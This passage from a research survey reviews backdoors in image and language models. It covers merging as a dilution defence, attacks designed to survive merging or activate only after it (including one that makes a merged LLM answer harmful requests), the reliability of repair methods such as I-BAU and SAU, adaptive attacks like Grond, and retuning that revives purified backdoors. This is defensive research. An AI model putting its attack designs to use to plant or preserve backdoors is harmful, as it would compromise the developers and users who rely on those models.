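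When the clean models had been trained on other data, the result depended on which ones were used. Arora and colleagues averaged the rare-word model with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews. Averaging with the IMDB model alone left an ASR of 99.5%, and averaging with the Amazon model alone left 78.0%, but averaging with all three reduced it to 13.1%.

Merging also worked for larger language models. ASR for the rare-word trigger fell to 7.0% in Llama 2 and 5.0% in Mistral, both 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned for the same film-review task. In another test, the trigger made a text-generating model produce a fixed harmful string. Averaging that model with one clean model cut ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, a much better result than averaging BERT with one clean model. The merged model scored between the clean and backdoored models on four standard benchmarks, so averaging with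 a poor model lowers the scores.

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found the same dilution in image models based on CLIP, where backdoors that had worked almost perfectly in a single model mostly stopped working after merging. *BadJudge* (2025) applies the idea to language models that grade other models' answers, averaging two models from the same base equally. Merging suits these judges because developers already use it to combine different grading styles.

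### When averaging should and shouldn't work

Write θ_base for the shared pre-trained weights and τ_i for the change that fine-tuning made to model i. The average is then

merged weights = θ_base + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n) / n

If n models all learned the same ordinary task, their weight changes reinforce one another and the averaged model still performs it. A backdoor in only one of them keeps 1/n of its original change. Suppose the trigger raises the target class's score by 6 and has to overcome a lead of 2 for the true class. If the effect shrinks in proportion, averaging two models reduces it to 3, which is still enough, but averaging five reduces it to 1.2, and the trigger fails. The effect doesn't shrink proportionally in real networks, but this explains why a backdoor can survive merging with one other model and disappear when merged with several.

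It also suggests why the strength of the backdoor matters. When Arora and colleagues averaged a model trained on poisoned data for nine passes with a clean model trained for three, ASR was 67.3%, well above the other combinations they tried. Training length mattered much less when they averaged all six models.

The dilution depends on the other models lacking the same backdoor. Arora and colleagues used a different trigger for each of their five attacks. If three of five developers had trained on the same poisoned public dataset, their models would probably have learned similar changes, and about three fifths of the backdoor would remain. A defender who downloads models from strangers usually can't check whether they share a backdoor.

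A backdoor in the pre-trained network is worse because adding more models from the same base doesn't dilute it. The formula divides the fine-tuning changes by n but leaves θ_base at full strength. Arora and colleagues found that merging removed a backdoor from a model whose pre-trained weights an attacker had poisoned, but the models it was merged with had started from clean weights. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites earlier work showing that pre-trained models can also have inherent triggers, natural weaknesses that act as backdoors without any attacker. Every model fine-tuned from such a base may share them.

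Merging is also limited in practice because the partners need the same architecture and, in Arora and colleagues' method, the same kind of task. Suitable partners are easy to find for a popular base model and a common task such as sentiment classification, but a specialised model may have none.

### Backdoors that survive merging

An attacker who expects merging can prepare for it. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes one useful model and hopes someone will merge it with others. The attacker controls that model's training but doesn't know which models will join it, which merging method the developer will use or how much weight each model will get.

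The BadMerging attack makes the backdoor work over a wide range of merging weights, including small ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, across several merging methods, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Merging more models weakened it only slightly. It could also target a task that another contributor's model had added. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning failed against it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) extended this kind of attack to language models.

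*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that merging activates. The attacker again controls only one model. On its own, that model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, so a platform that tests it finds nothing wrong. After a developer merges it with other safe models from the same base, the trigger makes the merged model answer harmful requests. The attack worked on several kinds of model and with several merging methods, even though the attacker doesn't know which partners or method the developer will choose.

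This makes merging risky as a precaution, because a developer could introduce a working backdoor while trying to remove one. Chen and colleagues recommend auditing models before and after merging.

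## Do the results hold when others repeat them, and what does removal cost?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who proposed a defence or from others who ran it as a baseline for their own. I-BAU is the easiest method to check against other evidence because many later papers include it.

### I-BAU as someone else's baseline

In its authors' tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left an ASR of 12% to 13% for the BadNets patch and the blended overlay. When Wei and colleagues ran it on Tiny ImageNet, it left 98.3% and 93.0%. It seems more likely that the settings didn't suit the new dataset than that Wei and colleagues, who had a rival method, took little care over the baseline. Their copy of I-BAU evidently worked, because on CIFAR-10 it reduced the BadNets ASR to 1.2%, which is lower than its own authors had reported and slightly lower than SAU's result.

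The two tests were very different. Zeng and colleagues repaired a small ten-class network with 500 clean images per class. Wei and colleagues repaired a larger 200-class network with about 25 clean images per class, and their poisoning rate was 10% instead of 20%.

The limit C on the length of the perturbation may matter too, because Tiny ImageNet pictures are twice as wide and high. An overlay of the same strength is twice as long, so a limit of 10, if nobody raised it, could exclude the blended trigger. It wouldn't exclude a 3 × 3 white patch, whose length is at most √27, or about 5.2, on a picture of any size. Something else must explain the BadNets result, perhaps the number of rounds or the step size. Both attacks use a fixed trigger, so the reason can't be I-BAU's assumption that one trigger works on every image, which Wei and colleagues criticise.

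I-BAU can still work with larger images and more classes. Peng and colleagues, who also had a rival method, found that I-BAU left an average attack success rate (ASR) of only 26.9% on ImageNet100. A baseline score probably shows what a user gets from the available code without much adjustment. That is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the method could do with good settings.

### Comparisons that don't introduce a new defence

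Dunnett and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They tested 16 repair methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, using four networks and three poisoning rates, for a total of 288 attack settings. They also varied the size of the clean set (2, 10 or 100 images per class) and repeated each repair with ten random clean sets. In all, they did 122,236 runs, mostly with the default settings of the BackdoorBench software.

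Each method's median results were compared with those of two simple baselines, fine-pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning. Among the methods that adjust weights, only SAU and FT-SAM left a lower attack success rate (ASR) than ordinary fine-tuning and recovered more triggered images. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Both methods reduced clean accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning did. I-BAU did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ASR, recovery and clean accuracy.

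This supports SAU's good results, at least for ASR, and counts against I-BAU. However, the ranking includes results from some very hard conditions, such as two images per class. That is only 20 images on CIFAR-10, while Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 in their main tests and never fewer than 100.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge", reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested 15 defences against five attacks on four networks. They used harder datasets than most papers do, including CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and kept every defence at its default settings. Four of them had helped develop BAN, one of the defences tested, but the paper doesn't propose a new defence.

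On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left an average ASR of about 25% and a clean accuracy of about 39%. On ImageNet-1K, ASR was below 5%, but clean accuracy was only 1% to 2%, so the repair left the model practically useless. ASR can be misleading on its own, since I-BAU was among the three defences whose ASR varied least between datasets. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

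None of these comparisons includes the path repair or TSC. The case for TSC still rests on its authors' own tests.

### How I-BAU fails

A Cambridge master's thesis gives a closer view of I-BAU's instability. Aramandla (2024), in *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two blended patterns, a faint patch and a change to the image's frequencies. With two poisoning rates and five clean-set sizes, from 100 to 3,000 images, there were 40 I-BAU repairs. They fall into five groups:

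| Result of the repair | Number of repairs |
|---|---|
| Training broke down, leaving zero accuracy | 12 |
| Accuracy fell to 11% or 26% | 2 |
| ASR stayed above 80% | 15 |
| ASR fell to about 45% | 2 |
| ASR fell below 10%, with accuracy of 79% to 87% | 9 |

Eight of the nine successful repairs were against the patch. Aramandla attributes the breakdowns to exploding gradients, where the weight updates grow out of control. He reports that even small departures from good settings often caused them. More clean data didn't prevent the breakdowns. Against the checkerboard overlay, I-BAU changed almost nothing with 100 to 500 clean images and broke down with 1,000 or 3,000.

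These figures don't establish I-BAU's normal failure rate, because Aramandla rewrote the code and adjusted the settings for only a few of the runs. The aim was to compare methods, not to get the best out of each. But the thesis shows what can happen when a user adapts the method without knowing the right settings.

A defender would notice a breakdown immediately and could try again with smaller steps. The 15 repairs that left ASR above 80% are more worrying. In one of them, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.0% while ASR stayed at 99.95%. A defender with only clean images to test on would see almost no change in accuracy and might conclude that the repair had worked.

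### What moves the scores

In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, the size of the clean set, the type of attack and the dataset affected the results most. With fewer clean images, most fine-tuning methods lost more clean accuracy and recovered the correct label for fewer triggered images. SAU was less affected, and pruning methods were mostly steady. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that complicated training objectives overfit when there is little data. They add that the research I-BAU cites to justify its approximate second derivatives assumes a large training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper reporting that the source of the clean images can matter as well as their number.

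The evidence on the poisoning rate is less consistent. Dunnett and colleagues found that it made little difference to most methods, although FT-SAM did worse at low rates. Abad and colleagues' average ASR for I-BAU on CIFAR-100 also hardly changed, from 24.6% when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned to 26.2% when 20% were. But averages over many attacks can hide large effects for particular attacks. After Aramandla used I-BAU with 100 clean images, the patch had an ASR of 99.6% at 1% poisoning and 3.9% at 10%. This fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that a heavily poisoned model can be easier to repair.

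Whether a repair works at all can depend on the network. Song and colleagues tested I-BAU against WaNet on CIFAR-100 and checked whether ASR fell to 10% or less at any point in the repair. It did in two of three attempts with ResNet18, but never with PreActResNet18, a close variant that applies the same operations in a different order. Against the Input-Aware attack, I-BAU reduced ASR to that level on both networks but not on VGG19.

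Results can vary between runs even when the settings are identical. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but ASR fluctuated a lot for more than half of them. Tables in this literature often report only one run per attack, so they can rank two methods in the wrong order by chance.

### Tuning with the trigger in hand

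Unlike a defender, a researcher who planted the backdoor can choose the step size, number of rounds or pruning threshold by measuring ASR.

Suppose a researcher saves the model at seven points during a repair, and the backdoor has a one-in-three chance of being inactive at each point. If the points were independent, at least one would look successful 94% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.94), while a defender who had to pick a point blindly would succeed 33% of the time. Points in the same run are not independent, so the real gap is smaller, but choosing the best point always favours the researcher. It helps unstable methods most, since a method that gives the same result at every point gains nothing from the choice.

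Song and colleagues made this kind of choice openly. They saved I-BAU's model after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds, discarded the versions with an ASR above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the rest. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU then lost at most 5.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with about 40 in Abad and colleagues' tests. The selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because the networks and attacks were partly different and Song and colleagues also used a small step size. Still, the two figures give some idea of how much I-BAU's apparent loss of accuracy depends on who sets it up and what information they have.

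Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender can tune only for clean accuracy, and that setting images aside for tuning leaves fewer for the repair. The setting that best preserves accuracy is often the one that changes the model least, which is likely to leave the backdoor in place. A fairer test would choose every setting using some attacks and report results on others. Using the official defaults everywhere, as Abad and colleagues did, comes close to this, but it penalises methods whose defaults were chosen for one small dataset.

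### Accuracy and computing time

Researchers often don't report a defence's running time or its effect on accuracy. In the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 48% of the defences presented at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences had clean accuracy figures. About 5% had running times. Most of the papers also didn't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

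That last omission matters because defenders often don't know whether a model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues' untouched CIFAR-100 models averaged about 80% accuracy across the four networks. After I-BAU, models without a backdoor averaged 39.6%. Few people would accept that loss as a precaution, though better settings would presumably reduce it.

Some methods need too much computing time or memory for large problems. Because of the computing time, Dunnett and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10. In Abad and colleagues' tests, three of the defences didn't finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

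The newer repairs also take a lot of computation, although they use few images. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, TSC trains six curves for 200 passes each, which means processing three million images, counting repeats. SAU makes 100 passes, but its five search steps run through two models, which brings it to roughly the same total. Training a new network for 100 passes over all 50,000 images would mean processing five million. By this rough count, either repair takes more than half as much computation as training from scratch. The main reason to repair a model of this size is therefore a lack of trustworthy data rather than the saving in computation.

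### Damage to single classes

Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide serious damage to a few classes. If one class out of 100 loses 30 points and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. If another class meanwhile gains 30 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Song and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, measured this damage directly. For each class c, they define the preservation loss as

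D_c = max(0, accuracy on class c before repair − accuracy on class c after repair)

Gains count as zero, so a gain in one class can't cancel a loss in another. Song and colleagues report the worst-class loss, which is the largest D_c, and the tail loss, which is the average D_c over the worst-affected fifth of the classes.

They tested six repair methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware. For each combination of dataset and attack, they used every method to repair the same backdoored model three times, each time with a different random 5% of the training images. They used only ASR and overall accuracy to choose which version of each repaired model to examine, as described above, and looked at individual classes only afterwards. The repairs they examined therefore scored well on the usual measures.

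The table shows their results for I-BAU. Changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 3.6% | −2.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 1.5% | −1.9 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 1.1% | −1.1 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 0.8% | −4.6 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
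| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 6.8% | −1.5 | 11.7 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | 4.8% | −0.7 | 15.9 | 29.5 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.0% | −1.0 | 11.0 | 29.4 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 0.0% | +0.7 | 4.3 | 16.4 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

The traffic-sign classifier in the last row became slightly more accurate overall, but its accuracy on one type of sign fell by 25 points. If that sign matters for safety and nobody ever triggers the backdoor, the repair may have done more harm than good.

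Other methods had the same problem. D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point, almost eliminated the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-100 and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by 25 points. ANP caused the largest loss. After a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, it lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on one class by 52. In the same setting, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the worst class by only 13.7 points and reduced the ASR to 1.8%. But it didn't reduce the Input-Aware attack's ASR below 10% on any of the three datasets with the main networks.

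Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair changed the results for 20 of those images at random, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy on the class would typically move by about 4.5 points. The largest drop among 100 classes would be around 11 points. The loss after fine-tuning may be mostly noise, but losses of 25 to 52 points are much too large for that.

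In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was not the worst affected in any repetition, although it might be expected to suffer most because a repair discourages the model from choosing it. ANP's 52-point loss, however, was on the target class. Different methods also mostly damaged different classes. Song and colleagues compared the sets of worst-affected classes for pairs of methods, and the median share of classes in either set that appeared in both was 0.22. The pattern also held when they changed the target class or the network on CIFAR-100, although the size of the losses varied.

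A defender therefore can't predict which classes to watch and has to check them all, which takes more clean data than the repair. In a 5% clean set for CIFAR-100, each class has about 25 images, so one image changes the class's measured accuracy by four percentage points. The model has also trained on those images, so it will probably do better on them than on new ones.

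## Can an attacker who knows the defence plant a backdoor that survives it?

Most of the attacks tested so far are older than the defences they were tested against. Real attackers can read the same papers as defenders, and the code for the path repair and I-BAU is public. An adaptive attacker designs the backdoor around the defence that the victim will probably use. The BadMerging attack, for example, is designed around model merging.

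### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker who can only poison training data has limited room to adapt. They choose the trigger, the labels and the number of poisoned examples, but someone else trains the network. Zeng and colleagues designed I-BAU to defend against this attacker. Wei and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls the whole training process, and who can add terms to the loss function or edit the weights directly. This attacker can also check that the backdoor works before handing over the model.

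An attacker may know only that the victim will fine-tune the model somehow, or may know the exact algorithm and its default settings. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can't touch the clean set used for the repair, because adding triggered images with the attacker's label would train the backdoor back in. Keeping the clean set private gives only partial protection, because an attacker who has the original training data can draw a similar sample from it and rehearse the repair.

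A fair adaptive test should let the attacker run the defence on trial models and adjust the training until the trigger still works afterwards and clean accuracy stays normal. The defender would then repair the released model using a different clean set from the attacker's and settings chosen without knowing the attack success rate (ASR). The test also needs a control that applies the same defence, with the same settings, to a model with an ordinary backdoor. If that backdoor also survives, the cause may be poor settings.

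### The path-aware attack

Zhao and colleagues tested their path repair against an attacker who knows that the defender will train a curve between two models. The attacker can use the same path loss as the defender but can't alter the clean set. The attack has three steps:

1. Train two backdoored VGG models on CIFAR-10, with a trigger patch on 10% of the training images.
2. Train a curve between them on the same poisoned data, adjusting the two endpoints as well as the middle point. The trigger then works more than 95% of the time along the whole curve.
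3. Release only the two endpoints.

The defender uses clean images to train a new curve between these endpoints. The attack narrowed the range of t in which most models had a low ASR from 0.1–0.9 to roughly 0.25–0.75. A defender who used t = 0.1, as in Zhao and colleagues' main results for this network, might therefore have kept a working backdoor.

Inside the smaller range, the repair still worked. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent for different numbers of clean images.

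| Method | 2,500 | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, t = 0.27 | 90 / 3.8 | 87 / 2.9 | 81 / 4.2 | 75 / 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 88 / 4.1 | 84 / 4.6 | 80 / 3.9 | 69 / 5.9 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 87 / 29 | 85 / 48 | 81 / 77 | 79 / 81 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the path repair withstands the attack, but their experiment is a weak test of this. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost as well, so the backdoor wasn't hard to remove. With 50 clean images, both methods kept more accuracy than they did against the ordinary attack (75% instead of 63% for the path, and 69% instead of 46% for fine-tuning), possibly because the attacker's extra training improved the endpoints. The experiment also covers only one trigger, one dataset and one network.

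The attacker in this test also made the trigger work along a different curve from the one the defender uses. The defender never receives the middle point of the attacker's curve and trains a new one, which supplies 39% of the weights at t = 0.27. A stronger attacker would simulate the defender's clean training and look for endpoints whose backdoor survives it.

An attacker who supplies both models has the simpler option of making them nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues recommend switching to the single-model repair in this case. But Peng and colleagues found that a blended overlay still had an ASR of 99% after that repair, so the attacker could lead the defender to use the weakest version of the method.

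### Adaptive tests of I-BAU and SAU

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on eleven kinds of attack but didn't adjust any of them to survive it. Ten came from earlier work, and some of these, such as WaNet, could already evade earlier defences. Zeng and colleagues designed the eleventh, the Hello Kitty replacement, as an extreme case. They write that they look forward to seeing the first attack that can evade I-BAU. Wei and colleagues tested SAU on seven attacks, all from earlier work. An obvious way to attack either method is to use a trigger larger than its search limit, although SAU has removed some triggers of this kind.

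Later papers provide indirect evidence by testing I-BAU and SAU against attacks that break assumptions many defences share. The attackers in these tests hadn't practised against either method, so an attacker who knew the defence could probably do better.

### Triggered images that look clean inside the network

Many defences assume that triggered images form a separate cluster in a network's hidden layers, away from clean images of the target class. In 2023, Qi, Xie and colleagues introduced two attacks that avoid this, Adap-Blend, which uses an overlay as its trigger, and Adap-Patch, which uses patches. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The attacker leaves the correct label on some of the triggered training images, so the trigger alone doesn't reliably indicate the target class. The attacker also varies the trigger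 during training and keeps it weak, then uses a stronger version on the finished model.

I-BAU and SAU don't look for clusters, so these attacks don't necessarily defeat them. Xu and colleagues found that I-BAU reduced Adap-Blend's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 37.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.4%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, SAU reduced ASR from 84.9% to 5.5% for Adap-Blend, but only from 88.0% to 31.9% for Adap-Patch. Accuracy fell by five to seven points.

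When triggered images and clean images of the target class have similar features, a repair can also do more damage to clean accuracy, because changing the network's answer to one group will tend to change its answer to the other. Zhu and colleagues tested this on BI-BAU, their newer form of adversarial unlearning. They strengthened both attacks by adding a training objective that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class. An attacker must control the training process to do this.

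BI-BAU still reduced ASR to 2.3% for Adap-Blend and 9.6% for Adap-Patch, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. The average loss was 17.6 points, compared with about 8 and 10 points against the original attacks. Many defenders would reject a repair that reduced accuracy this much, leaving the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with even more closely mixed features might defeat BI-BAU. This experiment is the closest to a real adaptive test among those on adversarial unlearning described here, although the attacker relied on a general principle and didn't simulate the repair beforehand.

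### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proposed two properties that help explain which backdoors are easy to remove. One is orthogonality between the gradients of the two tasks that a backdoored network learns. If g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean images and g_b is the gradient of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, the backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task when these gradients are at right angles (g_b · g_c = 0).

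A defender who wants to remove the backdoor has to raise the loss on triggered images, for example by moving the weights a short distance η along g_b. To a first approximation, the clean loss then changes by

η · (g_b · g_c)

If the gradients are orthogonal, this change is zero, and the defender can weaken the backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy. If instead both gradients have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, a step that raises the backdoor loss by 0.1 also raises the clean loss by 0.05. An attack with low orthogonality forces this trade-off on the defender.

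Linearity concerns how the network turns a triggered input into an output. According to the summary in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), a thoroughly poisoned network carries out its backdoor through an affine map, Wx + b. Adding a fixed change δ to the input of such a map changes the output by Wδ for every image, which suits defences that look for one change that works on all images. If a backdoor has low linearity, the effect of the same change can vary more from image to image.

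Zhu and colleagues tested three attacks that they describe as having low orthogonality: the clean-label attack SIG; Refool, which uses reflections as its trigger; and Narcissus, which builds a trigger from features of the target class. The table compares them with two older attacks, all tested with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using a 5% clean set. The BI-BAU results are for the version that doesn't need to know the target class.

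| Attack (clean accuracy / ASR, %) | No defence | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90.0 / 99.7 | 89.9 / 1.5 | 84.8 / 2.4 | 88.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended overlay | 91.0 / 100.0 | 90.0 / 46.4 | 85.5 / 8.0 | 88.3 / 0.2 |
| Refool | 91.3 / 99.3 | 85.1 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 3.1 | 87.2 / 4.1 |
| SIG | 88.8 / 99.4 | 85.8 / 93.6 | 82.6 / 35.2 | 78.3 / 0.5 |
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 99.8 | 88.7 / 99.7 | 85.9 / 10.3 | 82.3 / 2.2 |

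BI-BAU's results fit the theory well. It removed all five backdoors, but accuracy fell by about 11 points on SIG and 9 on Narcissus, compared with 2 on BadNets. SAU's results fit less well, because it lost 5 to 6 points on most attacks and still removed Refool and most of Narcissus. Low orthogonality therefore makes a backdoor harder to remove but doesn't guarantee that it survives. These tests also don't separate the effect of low orthogonality from that of low linearity.

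I-BAU's failures against SIG and Narcissus depend on the experimental settings as well as the attacks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, which also used CIFAR-10 and a 5% clean set, I-BAU reduced SIG's ASR to 1.3%. The poisoning rate may explain part of the difference, since SIG is often easier to remove when the attacker has poisoned more of the data. Xu and colleagues used a smaller clean set than Zhu and colleagues, yet found that I-BAU left Narcissus with an ASR of 51.7%, about half of what Zhu and colleagues reported.

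Zhu and colleagues also overstate how badly other defences did. They write that BTI-DBF left Narcissus with an ASR of 80.9%, but their table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.4% for BTI-DBF.

### Spreading the backdoor over many neurons

Pruning works best when a backdoor depends mostly on a few neurons. Xu and colleagues found that each of 12 existing attacks failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence on CIFAR-10. They then designed Grond, an attack meant to survive all of these defences. In Grond, the attacker controls the training process and delivers a finished model.

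Grond's trigger is a faint universal perturbation that pushes images towards the target class. The attacker computes it on a separate clean network and adds it only to training images that already belong to the target class. After each pass over the training data, the attacker looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to input changes and replaces their weights with the average for their layer. This works like repeated pruning during training, so the backdoor spreads across many neurons instead of concentrating in a few prominent ones.

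To check this, Xu and colleagues used the real trigger to find and remove the neurons that responded to it most. For ten older attacks, they could always remove the backdoor this way while keeping accuracy high. With Grond, removing these neurons also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Grond also survived I-BAU. The table gives the ASR after repair with a clean set equal to 1% of the training data. Xu and colleagues used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the newer InceptionNeXt for ImageNet200, which has larger photographs in 200 classes. AdvDoor is an older attack that also uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger.

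| Attack (ASR after I-BAU, %) | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 76.0 | 29.2 | 26.1 |
| Blended overlay | 8.8 | 38.3 | 30.8 |
| WaNet | 0.8 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| AdvDoor | 17.0 | 38.2 | 61.3 |
| Narcissus | 51.7 | 80.7 | 56.2 |
| Grond | 93.9 | 94.3 | 87.8 |

The BadNets row, which serves as a control, casts doubt on the test. After I-BAU, this simple patch attack still had an ASR of 76.0% on CIFAR-10, while Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both measured less than 2%. I-BAU was evidently not working well here, perhaps because Xu and colleagues gave it only 500 clean images. But poor settings can't easily explain the whole result, because Grond had the highest ASR of these attacks on all three datasets, and I-BAU worked well against several of the others.

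The size or form of the trigger doesn't explain Grond's survival either. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, so its length is at most 1.74, far below the limit of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used. The trigger is the same for every image, as I-BAU assumes. I-BAU's search could in principle find it, but may instead find other perturbations that exploit the network's natural weaknesses.

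It is also unclear whether spreading the backdoor is what protects it from I-BAU, because Xu and colleagues compared Grond with and without the spreading step only against two other defences, CLP and FT-SAM. After CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, the ASR on a ResNet-18 was 4.0% with the trigger alone and 87.9% when the attacker also spread the backdoor. After FT-SAM, the figures were 51.8% and 80.1%. On InceptionNeXt, CLP failed with or without spreading, but spreading raised the ASR after FT-SAM from 2.4% to 92.0%.

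A backdoor can also survive I-BAU without being spread out. DFBA, another attack in the same study, edits the weights directly and puts the backdoor into a single neuron in each layer except the last, whereas Grond spreads its backdoor out. DFBA's ASR was 100% after I-BAU, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 10.1% and fine-pruning almost eliminated it.

Grond is unusual mainly because it survived so many defences. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, its ASR stayed at 80% or higher after each of four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods. A defender facing DFBA could switch from I-BAU to fine-pruning, but switching among these nine methods would not have stopped Grond at the settings used. Xu and colleagues didn't test SAU, the path repair or TSC, so we don't know whether these would do better.

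## Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor is gone?

Even if purification disables a backdoor, an attacker may be able to revive what is left of it. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how close a purified model is to responding to the trigger again.

Suppose the trigger originally added 6 to the target class's score, and the true class led by 2 without it. Reducing the trigger's effect to 1.9 brings ASR to zero, as does reducing it to 0. After the first repair, a slight change to the weights or the trigger could make the backdoor work again. Researchers have looked for such remnants by briefly retraining purified models, altering the trigger, and measuring activity inside the network. The retraining tests give the clearest evidence that an attacker could often recover the backdoor from a model with a low ASR.

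### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned purified models for five passes over 1,000 training images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, they used five triggered images for the BadNets patch, one for the blended overlay, ten for SSBA and two for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. The remaining clean images kept accuracy on clean inputs from falling. A network that has never learned the backdoor should learn little of it from so few examples, so a fast rise in attack success rate suggests that part of the backdoor was still in the weights.

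Two models served as controls in the same test. One had never had a backdoor. The other came from exact purification, an idealised defence that assumes the defender knows the real trigger. It adds the trigger to 10% of the clean set and fine-tunes the model on these images with their correct labels.

The table gives ASR in percent for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. FST (feature shift tuning) is a form of fine-tuning that resets the network's final layer.

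| Model | Average before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Clean-label after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
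| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 | 92.1 |

The purified models and the controls have similar attack success rates (ASRs) before retuning but very different ones afterwards. One image with the blended overlay was enough for retuning to raise the I-BAU model's ASR from 5.8% back to 100%, while the same treatment raised the clean model's from 0.9% to 8.1%. Across all the settings Min and colleagues tried, retuning raised ASR by an average of about 82 percentage points for models purified with ANP and 85 for those purified with FST.

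The revival was weaker in some settings. On a larger network, ResNet-50, the I-BAU models regained an ASR of 98% for the blended overlay and 93% for SSBA, but only 18% for BadNets and 24% for the clean-label attack. When only 1% of the training images were poisoned, ANP's ASR for the blended overlay stayed below 1% after retuning. A low ASR can therefore be genuine, but nobody could have distinguished these cases from the others from ASR alone.

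The result depends heavily on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues point out that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have raised a clean model's ASR considerably. The test therefore measures how fast a model learns the backdoor compared with a clean model, and a result without that comparison means little.

A backdoor that returns quickly after retuning may have only partly survived purification. The purified model might keep the filters that detect the trigger but lose their link to the target class. Retuning would then restore the link, which is quick to learn when those filters already exist. The difference matters little to a defender, since an attacker could exploit either a complete or a partial backdoor.

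Exact purification is a less neutral control than the clean model because it trains the network to classify images with this trigger correctly. Retuning has to undo that training before it can instil the opposite behaviour. The clean model had no such training, and its ASR still stayed low, so the main comparison doesn't depend on exact purification. Exact purification adds evidence that a repair can start from backdoored weights and still resist revival of the backdoor. Min and colleagues attribute this resistance to how far exact purification moves the weights from the backdoored model.

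To use retuning as an attack, someone must be able to change the purified model's weights. An outsider normally can't, but many users fine-tune a model again for their own task. An attacker who got five triggered images into a fine-tuning set of 1,000 would have poisoned only 0.5% of it.

### Other retuning results

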